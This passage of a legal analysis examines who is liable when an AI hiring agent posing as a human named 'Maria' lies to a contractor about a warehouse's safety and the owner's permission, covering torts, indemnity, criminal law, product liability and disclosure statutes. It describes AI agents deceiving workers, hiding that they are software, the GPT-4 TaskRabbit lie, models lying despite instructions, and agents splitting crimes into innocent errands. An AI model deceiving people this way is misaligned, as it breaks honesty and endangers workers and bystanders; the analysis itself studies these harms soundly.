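The contractor's case is harder if the agent found the plan online a minute before answering the contractor and nobody at the retailer knew about it. The contractor could ask the court to treat the agent's information as the retailer's, as the law does with human agents. But it would be simpler to argue that a careful retailer would have set up the agent to report any hazards it found, because that argument depends on a human decision and not on what the agent supposedly knew.

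The retailer might point to a passage in *Kinsman* that the California Supreme Court revised by order. It refers to a hirer who was not "itself actually on notice" of a concealed hazard, which suggests that someone at the company must actually have known of the hazard. But the passage concerns injuries that one contractor's workers cause to another's, and the court still used the words "should have known" when it restated the rule in *Gonzalez*.

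A more practical objection is that this approach could discourage businesses from giving their agents useful documents. Withholding them would be a poor strategy for the retailer, because an agent that says "the floor is clear" without having a plan is giving an assurance that nobody has checked, which can be careless under section 311 anyway.

### If the contractor is really an employee

If a court decides that the contractor was the retailer's employee, workers' compensation should cover the $18,000 no matter who knew about the pit or whether anyone was careless. The contractor's own carelessness would normally not reduce the payment, whereas a negligence award for the same bills would fall to $13,500 if the contractor was a quarter to blame.

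In return, employees usually can't sue their employer in tort, so they can't recover damages for pain and suffering. They can still sue other companies, including the software firm. A California employer without workers' compensation insurance loses its protection from tort claims, and the law presumes it was negligent. That could be expensive for a business that didn't realize it was an employer. Whether someone who does a single errand is an employee depends on the state's test for employment.

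### Liability to the warehouse owner

The contractor can be liable to the owner despite believing everything Maria said. Trespass requires only that a person meant to enter the land. A reasonable but mistaken belief that the owner agreed is not a defence unless the owner caused the mistake. The owner did nothing to mislead the contractor, so the owner can claim the $3,000.

The owner can sue the retailer too. Trespass includes intentionally causing someone else to enter, and photographs of a building's interior are hard to get without anyone going in. The retailer might say that it expected its agent to ask for permission or buy existing pictures. The owner could then argue in negligence that a careful business would have told the agent not to send anyone in without confirmed permission. The Privette doctrine restricts claims by contractors and their workers, not by neighbours or bystanders,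 so it would not help the retailer.

The same lie could also get someone else injured. Suppose the agent says the building is empty, and the contractor moves a stack of pallets, which falls on a warehouse employee. In *Randi W.*, former employers had written letters recommending a school employee without mentioning complaints about his sexual misconduct, and a student at his new school sued them. The California Supreme Court held that a misleading recommendation could make its writers liable if it created a foreseeable and substantial risk of physical harm to a third person. The injured employee could make the same argument against the retailer, even though the agent lied only to the contractor.

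### Who ends up paying for the door

A contractor who pays the owner may be able to recover the money through indemnity, which makes someone else reimburse the whole payment. In the classic case, *Adamson v. Jarvis* (1827), an auctioneer sold goods on the instructions of a man who wrongly claimed the right to sell them. The true owner made the auctioneer pay, and the auctioneer then recovered the loss from the man who instructed him. An older rule prevented wrongdoers from claiming against each other, but the court limited it to people who must have known they were acting unlawfully.

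Section 886B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts has a similar rule for two people who are liable for the same harm. The one who pays for both can claim indemnity from the other if they followed the other's directions and reasonably believed them to be lawful, or if they justifiably relied on the other's misrepresentation. The contractor could use both grounds if the court treats the agent's messages as the retailer's and finds that the retailer was also liable to the owner.

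Good faith alone may not entitle the contractor to recover from the principal. Woodward writes in *Right Of Tort Feasor To Indemnity* that an agent who "knew or ought to have known" that the act was wrongful cannot recover. The contractor's claim therefore depends on how the door broke, particularly on what the contractor did after finding it locked.

| What happened at the door | Owed to the owner | Likely indemnity | Contractor's final loss |
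|---|---|---|---|
| Maria had said it would be open, and the lock broke when the contractor pushed | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Maria said that the owner wanted the contractor to force it | $3,000 | $3,000 if it was reasonable to believe her | $0 or $3,000 |
| The contractor forced it without asking anyone | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

The contractor has a weak position in the last case because permission to enter a building does not include permission to break into it. Even if Maria's story had been true, the owner could have objected to a smashed door. In the second case, the contractor would have to explain why an owner who had agreed to a survey could not send someone with a key. A court might also divide the cost instead of awarding the contractor all or none of it.

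Snell & Wilmer's *Common Law Indemnity Claim Affirmed on Justifiable Beliefs* describes a rule that allows someone to be reimbursed if another person's fault made them liable and they paid in the justifiable belief that they owed the money. A contractor who pays the owner a doubtful bill just to avoid an argument could therefore find it harder to recover from the retailer.

A promise from Maria to "cover any trouble" would protect a contractor who believed the story, but not one who had realized it was false. The Daily Journal's *Indemnity primer* explains that indemnity in California can come from a contract or from general fairness, but that a contract cannot cover acts that people know are illegal when they do them. California employees have stronger protection, because their employer must generally cover losses that result from following its directions, unless they believed at the time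 that the directions were unlawful.

Without such a promise, the outcome is hard to predict. McNulty (2009) reviews almost 120 years of Iowa cases, starting in 1881, and finds that the courts have struggled to justify indemnity consistently. Indemnity is also worthless if the contractor can't find the retailer or the retailer has no money. The contractor owes the owner $3,000 whether or not the retailer reimburses them.

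### Crimes committed through innocent people

A deceived worker is less likely to be criminally liable than civilly liable, because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. In England, for example, people who damage property are not guilty of criminal damage if they honestly believe that the owner agreed to the damage. A contractor who believed that the owner wanted the door forced would have a defence to that charge, but the owner could still claim the $3,000.

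The person who tells the lie can be guilty instead. Lawyers call the deceived person an "innocent agent" and treat whoever used them as having committed the crime. Krook's main example is *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, unaware of the poison, gave it to their child. The child died, and the husband was guilty of murder although he had not given the child the apple himself. If a human Maria had got the contractor to take someone else's property by pretending it was hers, she would be guilty of the theft.

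Krook argues that this doctrine can fail when an AI agent is in the husband's position. An agent might divide a criminal plan into lawful errands and give each one to a different worker. The workers are innocent because they don't know about the plan, and the agent can't commit a crime because it is not a legal person. If the user asked only for something lawful and the developer didn't foresee what the agent would do, nobody is guilty.

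Krook measures the gap using five scenarios, each with four possible defendants: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker. The defendant is clearly guilty in only one of the 20 outcomes, where a user deliberately orders a crime. Ten outcomes depend on what the defendant knew, intended or carelessly ignored, and in the other nine the defendant is not liable.

These figures make the gap look bigger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which can't be guilty in any scenario. Another is a user nobody can identify, but police have the same problem with anonymous human criminals. Krook's strongest case is the one in which an agent with a lawful goal chooses a criminal method without the user's knowledge.

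### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Some users who deny knowing about a crime would still be guilty. In English law, people are reckless if they take a risk they are aware of and it is unreasonable to take it. If a retailer learned that its agent had sent workers through locked doors, and then gave the agent another warehouse job without changing anything, the retailer could be reckless about damage to the next door. But recklessness is enough for only some offences, such as criminal damage. Theft requires dishonesty and an intention to permanently deprive the owner of the property.

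For a few offences, very serious carelessness is enough. If the contractor had died in the pit, an English prosecutor could consider gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require intent to harm. The prosecutor would need to prove an obvious and serious risk of death and conduct bad enough to deserve criminal punishment. Ignoring several earlier falls might meet that standard even if failing to read one site plan did not.

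Wilful blindness covers people who avoid learning the truth because they already suspect it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court drew on criminal law to define it. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly likely to be true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A user who types "get me the files and don't tell me how" may be wilfully blind, but only if they thought a crime was highly likely, not if they just had a vague feeling that the agent might cut corners.

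The doctrine can apply to workers too. Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and decides not to ask questions may be guilty. Under *Johnson v. Youden* (1950), someone who helps with an offence is guilty only if they know the essential facts, but they need not know that those facts amount to a crime. The contractor is at risk if they find the door locked, conclude that Maria is almost certainly lying and deliberately don't call the owner, but not if they are only slightly puzzled by the missing key.

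Dividing the plan into errands makes wilful blindness much harder to prove against the workers, because someone who only collects a parcel has nothing to be suspicious about. Krook's gap therefore remains where the user honestly expected a lawful result and each worker saw only a harmless part. Krook considers this unjust to the victim and bad for deterrence. But criminal law often leaves harm unpunished when nobody was seriously at fault, and the victim may still have a negligence claim against a user or software firm that set up the agent carelessly.

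The more immediate danger for workers may be that they are easy to find. Krook points out that if the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, so the police have a reason to look for a way to hold the worker responsible. A contractor who has kept Maria's messages can at least show what she said about the owner's permission.

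## Claims against the company that built the model

The developer usually has far more money than the retailer or the deployer and is easier to find. But the contractor can't claim the fee from it and has almost no chance of proving that it committed fraud. That leaves negligence and product liability. Product liability is attractive because a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes even if the company was careful.

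The deployer sold the finished agent, and the developer supplied the model, a component of the agent much as an engine is a component of a car. The contractor could sue either company or both.

### What is defective about a model that lies

CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the rules that most American courts start from. Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that sells an unreasonably dangerous product is liable for physical harm to the "user or consumer". The contractor neither bought nor used the agent, but courts have generally let injured bystanders sue too. The 1998 Restatement on product liability refers to "harm to persons or property", without limiting this to users or consumers. It recognizes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

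A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a driver said the rear axle of his nearly new truck had come apart and made him hit two parked cars. Ford said the collision had broken the axle. A jury awarded the driver $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial court hadn't asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications or "planned output".

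Maria's lies don't fit this category well. The copy of the model that wrote to the contractor was identical to the copies that were telling the truth elsewhere. If the developer has published a rule that its model must be honest, the contractor could argue that a lie departs from the planned output. But that reading would make almost every mistake a manufacturing defect, and the Texas court held that a product's failure doesn't by itself prove a defect.

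A failure-to-warn claim is more plausible. The developer can't warn the contractor directly, but it can warn the deployer and the retailer. Telling them that "output may contain errors" would probably not be enough if the developer knew that the model sometimes deceives people when honesty would interfere with its task. A retailer that knew this might have had someone approve the agent's messages about safety before it sent them. The contractor would have to show that the retailer would have read the warning and acted on it, which would be hard to prove about a small shop.

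### A safer design and its cost

Most claims about AI will concern design. Under section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Many states require the claimant to identify such an alternative. Others ask what an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is awkward to apply here because the contractor didn't know there was a product.

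The cheapest alternative is for the agent to begin every conversation by stating that it is software and naming the account holder. This disclosure would cost almost nothing to build, although some workers would turn the job down, as Luna predicted. It might not have prevented the claim over the $18,000, however, because a contractor who knew that software was hiring might still have believed what it said about the floor.

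It would help more if the agent refused to call a site safe without a document to support the statement, and instead told the worker that it didn't know. If the retailer objects that workers would then ask for more money or back out, a court shouldn't count that against the design, because that is how people respond when they know the risk they are taking.

Better training might reduce every kind of lie, but it is the hardest alternative to prove. The contractor's expert would have to name a training method that was available when the model went on sale and show that it worked. The method might also make the model worse at legitimate pretence, such as writing fiction. In the *AI-LieDar* tests, some models lied even when directly instructed to be truthful.

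Courts also have to compare the costs and benefits of the alternative. Suppose that 100 sites in every 10,000 jobs have a hazard marked on the plan. The ordinary agent wrongly calls 16 of them safe, and an agent with the refusal rule wrongly calls 2 safe. If one false assurance in ten leads to an $18,000 injury, avoiding 14 of them saves $25,200. The rule also makes the agent decline to vouch for 12% of the 9,900 safe sites, and a manager has to check those 1,188 plans at $3 each, for a total of $3,564. On these invented figures, the rule is a reasonable alternative unless building and running it costs more than $21,636 per 10,000 jobs.

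McGuireWoods, a law firm, notes that this test raises questions for adaptive software that don't arise for ordinary manufactured goods. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) makes the related objection that nobody can trace an output to specific programming. That makes it hard to explain why a model lied, but a claimant doesn't need a full explanation. An expert can run both versions of the agent on the same plans and count the false answers, a comparison that wasn't possible with Ledesma's wrecked truck.

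The developer's best defense is that the deployer was responsible for building the refusal rule into its product. The developer sells a general-purpose model, whereas the deployer knew about the site visits. Under American law, a component's maker is generally liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product defective. The contractor would therefore do better to argue that a readiness to deceive people is a defect in the model itself.

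### Whether American law treats software as a product

All of this assumes the agent is a product. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property", and Berbari and Laws describe several cases in which courts followed that approach. In *James v. Meow Media* (2000), a federal court in Kentucky held that the ideas and expressive content in video games are not products. In *Eberhart v. Amazon.com* (2018), a federal court in New York treated an online retailer's website as a service.

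Courts have since become more willing to look at particular features. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) traces the change to litigation over social media addiction, where a federal court in California compared individual design features with tangible goods instead of treating a whole platform as either a product or a service.

The leading AI decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. Her complaint alleged, among other things, that many of the app's characters "insist that they are real people" when asked. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech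 barred her claims.

The court let the product claims proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product so far as the alleged defects were in the app's design, not in the ideas it expressed. This distinction matters to the contractor because "The floor is clear" is the content of a message, and defendants commonly argue that chatbot output is speech. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that claimants now target guardrails, default settings and marketing instead. The contractor should likewise complain that the agent could give safety assurances without checking them, not just that one assurance was false.

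Even so, a court could decide that the complaint about design is really about content. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like technical instruments. An answer about one floor, given to someone about to walk on it, seems more like a chart than an encyclopedia.

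*Garcia* is also the closest a court has come to considering a model developer's liability. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but the court allowed a claim against it as a "component part manufacturer". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind that ruling, including that Google first built the underlying model and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A developer that sells the same standard access to thousands of deployers could argue that it had no such role in integrating its models into their products.

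The case also did not settle the law. The court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. Other cases are still at an early stage. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco court coordinated 12 suits over psychological harm. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, a federal judge refused to pause another case against the company despite a similar one in state court. That refusal was not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. In October, OpenAI was still arguing that it isn't one in three Florida suits over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

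### Why the injury counts and the fee does not

If the contractor gets past these obstacles, the $18,000 in medical bills is the kind of loss that product liability covers. The $335 usually isn't, because it is pure economic loss. Courts generally leave such losses to contract law, where people can agree on a price for the risk. Otherwise, a model's developer could owe money for every invoice an agent left unpaid.

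In the warehouse example, the contractor fell after taking the photographs, so the fall did not cause the loss of the $300 fee. If the contractor had fallen before taking any photographs and been unable to finish the job, the $300 would be earnings lost through an injury, and the contractor could normally claim it along with the medical bills.

The $3,000 for the door is property damage, but the door's owner would have to bring the claim. The developer would reply that the contractor chose to break in.

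### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software, which avoids the American argument about whether software is a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to implement it in national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If the retailer's agent went on the market before then, the contractor would have to rely on the 1985 rules, and it was never clear that those applied to software supplied on its own.

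A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Recital 13 excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and the developer could argue that this covers a sentence about a floor. But the contractor's complaint is about the software, which made up the sentence even though it had a plan that contradicted it.

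The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so it doesn't cover the warehouse door. It also doesn't cover pure economic loss, such as the $335.

Several rules make it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively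 difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This would help the contractor considerably, because showing that a model repeatedly ignored a mark on a plan would be fairly cheap. Proving why it did so would be expensive, since the model has billions of internal settings.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the makers of a product and of its defective component can both be liable. An injured person can then claim the full amount from either. The model's developer has a defence if the defect comes from the deployer's design or instructions. For instance, if the deployer told the agent to claim to be human, the deployer would be responsible for that lie. The developer would find it harder to blame the deployer for the false answer about the floor, unless the deployer's software garbled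 the site plan before the model read it.

### The UK's 1987 Act

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable without fault, but it would probably not help the contractor. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the Act generally applies to AI only when it forms part of a physical product. On that view, the Act would apply to a delivery robot that ran the contractor over, but not to software that sent the contractor into a pit.

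The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. The terms of reference in its *Product Liability* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose". In October 2026, the Commission opened a consultation, which runs until 14 January 2027. Under the provisional proposals on its project page, *Product liability*, the definition of a product would include AI systems supplied digitally, and courts could presume a defect in cases of exceptional difficulty. Compensation would extend to property with mixed private and professional uses, but still wouldn't cover the warehouse door. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate.

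The table shows what product liability could yield in the warehouse example.

| Loss | United States | EU, under the new directive | UK, under the 1987 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 in medical bills | Yes, if the software is a product and defective | Yes, if the software is defective | No |
| $3,000 for the door | Possibly, if the owner sues | No | No |
| $335 in pay and travel | No | No | No |

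### What a careful developer should have foreseen

An English contractor would therefore have to sue the developer in negligence, as would an American one if a court decided that software is not a product. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce's Legal Statement says that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty of care for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses", because such models have so many possible uses. "Insufficiently tested" presumably refers to too little testing by the deployer, since otherwise a developer could escape a duty by not testing its own model.

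Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes another passage from the Statement that sounds much tougher. It says a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The two passages are compatible, but the result depends on how broadly a court describes the act. No developer could foresee a false statement about this pit, but a developer could much more easily foresee a false statement to a worker whom an agent needs for its task.

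OpenAI published the TaskRabbit exchange in 2023, and researchers have since measured how often models deceive people, so a developer would struggle to say in 2026 that it had no idea this could happen. If Herbosch is right that a defendant needs to foresee only the category of harm, the contractor has a good argument. The developer would answer that physical injury is a different category from the harm in the known incidents. The TaskRabbit worker solved a puzzle and Luna's recruits got jobs, which showed that models lie about themselves but not that their lies cause injuries. That answer will get weaker as more agents arrange physical work.

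This argument gives developers a reason not to publish their tests, but the incentive is limited because negligence also covers what a developer should have known, and a claimant can ask the court to order disclosure of internal results. Safety updates raise a similar concern. The Taskforce thinks a company that builds applications is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising but doubts that companies will stop updating, because leaving a known fault in place could itself be a breach.

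A contractor can more easily bring a claim against the deployer than against the developer. In the Taskforce's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans, the developer may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. A firm that sells an agent that hires workers for site visits is in much the same position, since a worker outside a locked building can't check the agent's statement about the floor inside.

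Showing that the harm was foreseeable doesn't prove that the developer was careless. A&O Shearman notes that most established model developers have extensive safeguards, which may be enough to meet the standard of care. The contractor would need evidence of a specific precaution the developer failed to take, and comparing the model with alternative designs could provide it.

The contractor can't recover the $335 from the developer through an ordinary negligence claim. Pinsent Masons' article on the draft Statement, *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, explains that liability for economic harm requires a "special relationship" in which one side has assumed responsibility to the other. The developer has no such relationship with the contractor. A claim for negligent misstatement probably wouldn't help either, because the Taskforce thinks a model's developer is unlikely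 to count as the maker of a chatbot's statements.

### Modified models, misuse and open weights

The developer may argue that someone else changed the model. Section 402A applies only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change", and under the EU directive a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability. Deployers nearly always adapt a model, at least by giving it standing instructions, so this defense depends heavily on which changes count as substantial.

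The *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would not count routine fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or writing prompts. That seems right, because developers sell models for other companies to adapt. The answer would be different if the deployer had fine-tuned the model on transcripts of successful scams. An expert could also test the unmodified model. If it made the same false statement about the floor, the deployer's changes probably didn't cause the problem.

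Misuse is a stronger defence. Legal IT Insider reports the Taskforce's view that misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. This defence doesn't fit the warehouse example, because the retailer never asked for a lie. If the retailer had typed "tell them whatever gets them inside", the developer would have a good defence, and the contractor would have a much better fraud claim against the retailer.

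Despite this defence, a developer could still be liable if its AI was obviously dangerous, or if it had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it, according to the passage that Pinsent Masons quotes. For example, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can suspend an account after repeated complaints about invented safety assurances.

The Taskforce also thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" by building a model without suitable safeguards. It expects such cases to be rare and compares developers of general-purpose models to knife manufacturers, who know that some buyers will use their knives to commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against a shipbroker that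 had sold a ship for scrap, knowing the ship would probably go to a dangerous breaking yard in Bangladesh.

Open-weight models make these defences harder to apply. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model on their own computers and train its safeguards away. The developer then can't suspend an account or force anyone to install an update. This helps the developer against a claim that it failed to prevent misuse after release, but not against a claim that it was careless to release the model. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer couldn't use a modification as a defence if it should have known the release would enable it, and removing safeguards would probably count as such a modification.

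The EU directive is more lenient because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a university that gave a model away. A company that releases a model free to attract customers for its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, and publishing the weights alone may not make a model open-source. If the exemption applies, the contractor can still claim the $18,000 from a deployer that builds the model into an agent and sells the agent, since the deployer is the manufacturer of the finished product.

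## Laws on disclosure, freelance pay and unfair practices

Outside contract law, the contractor usually has to prove that somebody was dishonest or careless, or that a product was defective. Under some statutes, the contractor has to prove less. These statutes set out what a business must disclose or when it must pay, and a business can break them even if nobody there read any of the messages. But legislators mostly wrote them for customers, and the contractor is selling a service to the retailer.

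### California's bot law

California has restricted undisclosed bots since July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage "a purchase or sale of goods or services" or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

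Buying a person's services probably counts. The statute covers a "purchase or sale" and doesn't require the deceived person to be the buyer, and a contractor who accepts a job is selling a service. The retailer could argue that legislators had in mind bots that push products on customers. They likely did, but the wording isn't limited to those bots.

Intent is the bigger obstacle. The law applies to a person who uses a bot in order to mislead, so a retailer that never asked its agent to pose as Maria can argue, as in a fraud case, that it did not intend to deceive anyone. A deployer that tells its agent to pose as human is more exposed, but it must also intend to deceive people about the content of the messages. The law is narrower than National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) suggests. The article says every bot that talks to Californians must identify itself, but an agent that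 hid its nature and told the truth about everything else might not break the law.

The contractor also can't sue under the bot law itself, because it gives no private right of action. According to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. People who lost money through an unlawful practice can also sue under that law, but only for an injunction or restitution. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court let employees recover unpaid wages as restitution. The contractor could try the same argument for the $335, but not for the $18,000 in medical bills.

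California allows private suits under its newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026. That law covers software that meets people's social needs, which an agent hiring a photographer doesn't do. A bill to strengthen the older bot law, AB 410, stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### Utah and Maine

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter requires a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it, regardless of intent, if the other person clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. Luna's policy of disclosing only when asked would satisfy this rule, but GPT-4's false claim about its eyesight would not.

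But the contractor is selling services, not buying them, and the Utah Code's *13-11-3 Definitions* limits "consumer transaction" mainly to supplying goods or services to someone for personal, family or household purposes. The definition also includes business opportunities, but only if the person has to spend money or property and perform services on a continuing basis, in a business new to them. An agent that sold people a $50 starter kit for daily errands might be covered, but one that hires somebody once to photograph a warehouse is not.

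Where the rule applies, the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces it with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also make the business give up money it gained from the violation and have that money paid to the people injured. A business can protect itself completely by having the agent disclose, at the start of the conversation and throughout it, that it is AI.

Maine goes further because its disclosure duty doesn't depend on the person asking. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business gives clear notice. "Maria" would fail that test even if nobody at the retailer meant to mislead anyone.

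A court would still have to accept that the contractor is a "consumer", which the section doesn't define. Even then, the contractor probably couldn't sue. A breach is an unfair trade practice, and the Maine Legislature's *Private remedies* provision allows only people who buy or lease something mainly for personal, family or household use to bring private claims. The state's Attorney General could sue, but has little reason to do so over one unpaid errand.

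### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European rule fits Maria best, because it protects any human who deals directly with an AI system, whether they are buying or selling. Article 50(1) requires providers to design such systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave some providers until 2 December to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but did not postpone the Article 50(1) duty.

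A "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In the warehouse example, the provider is the software firm that sold the agent. The retailer is a "deployer" under the Act, and article 50(1) puts no duty on it unless it built the agent itself. The article also doesn't expressly bind the developer of the underlying model. A provider outside the EU has to comply if it sells the agent there or if people use the agent's output there, though incidental or unforeseeable use alone shouldn't be enough.

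The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent that negotiates or concludes contracts must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. They add that if a provider can't predict when its agent will interact with a human, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely.

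The second disclosure would help the contractor more than the first, because it would reveal whom to sue. But its legal basis is weaker, because Article 50(1) mentions only that a person is dealing with AI, and the guidelines are not binding. A software firm could argue that the Commission has added a duty that legislators did not enact, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that.

A provider can usually satisfy the rule with one prominent notice before the first exchange, but not with a line in its terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general notice that a website uses AI. The agent should also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks or seems likely to be confused. No notice is necessary if a human properly reviews each message and sends it as the main correspondent, but the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty.

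The software firm's most promising defence is an exception for cases where the use of AI is obvious. It could argue that people who join a site called RentAHuman know that software does the hiring. The European Commission, however, would confine the exception to cases where an average person has almost no doubt that AI is being used. Two thirds of the RentAHuman posts that Mehta and Deshkumar collected came through the ordinary website, which is meant for people, so a worker has good reason to doubt that software is behind a given post.

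Anyone affected can complain to the national authority that supervises the market. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. A software firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000. The fine would not go to the contractor, and article 50 contains no provision on compensation. In some countries a breach might still support a civil claim. German law, for example, allows damages for breaking a statute meant to protect the injured person, but a court would have to decide that article 50 is such a statute and that the missing notice caused the fall. It is doubtful that the missing notice caused the fall, because the contractor might also have believed an agent that disclosed it was AI.

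### Freelance-payment laws

The contractor has a much more practical claim under the freelancer protection laws of several American states. California, Illinois and New York require a written contract that identifies the hiring party, describes the work and states the pay. The hiring party must pay by the agreed date or, if the contract sets none, within 30 days after the work is finished. The duty falls on whoever retains the freelancer, so it applies even if software wrote the messages and nobody at the retailer knew of them.

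Each law applies only if the value of one contract, or of all the contracts between the same two parties over 120 days, reaches a minimum. The table compares these minimums with the contractor's $300 fee and the $25 median price on RentAHuman.

| State | Minimum value | Jobs needed at $300 | Jobs needed at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $250 | 1 | 10 |
| Illinois | $500 | 2 | 20 |
| New York | $800 | 3 | 32 |

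The warehouse job alone would qualify only under California's law, which took effect in January 2025. A typical RentAHuman job falls far below all three minimums, and adding jobs together is hard for a worker who can't tell who is hiring. Someone who ran 32 errands for "Maria", "Tom" and "Claude" could qualify in New York if the same retailer used all three names, but would first have to find that out.

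Unlike the other two states' laws, California's protects only people who provide certain professional services, such as graphic design, marketing, writing and photography. The contractor was paid to take photographs, so they have a fair argument for being covered. A worker paid the same $300 to count the lorries outside the warehouse probably wouldn't be covered. The hiring party must also be in California.

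If the retailer never supplied a proper contract, it might also argue that the contractor isn't a protected photographer. The list of professional services comes from the state's Labor Code, which includes photographers who work "under a written contract" that fixes their pay and when they receive it. A court should reject this argument, because otherwise contractors would lose the law's protection whenever a hiring party broke the law by not giving them a proper contract.

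A California freelancer who isn't paid on time can recover up to twice the unpaid amount, so the contractor, who is owed $335, could recover up to $670. The court can add $1,000 if the contractor asked for a written contract before starting and the hiring party refused. It can also award legal fees, which may matter most because few lawyers would otherwise take a case about $335. Excluding legal fees, the contractor could recover up to $1,670 without proving what the retailer knew.

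Messages on the platform might themselves count as a written contract, since an electronic record is usually enough. But giving a false name for the hiring party would still break the law. A business can easily avoid this by having its agent put the company's name and address on every job.

Freelancers can sue in Illinois, New York and California. They can also complain to the Department of Labor in Illinois or the Attorney General in New York, and in California a public prosecutor can bring a case. These laws are still of little use if the account holder is anonymous or has no assets.

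England has no equivalent law on written contracts for freelancers. A contractor who is in business can use the Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998, which adds interest at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, plus a fixed £40 for debts under £1,000. These amounts are small, but they don't depend on fault either.

### The FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce throughout the United States. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the section and doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It can therefore pursue the retailer for what Maria wrote even if the retailer would win a fraud case.

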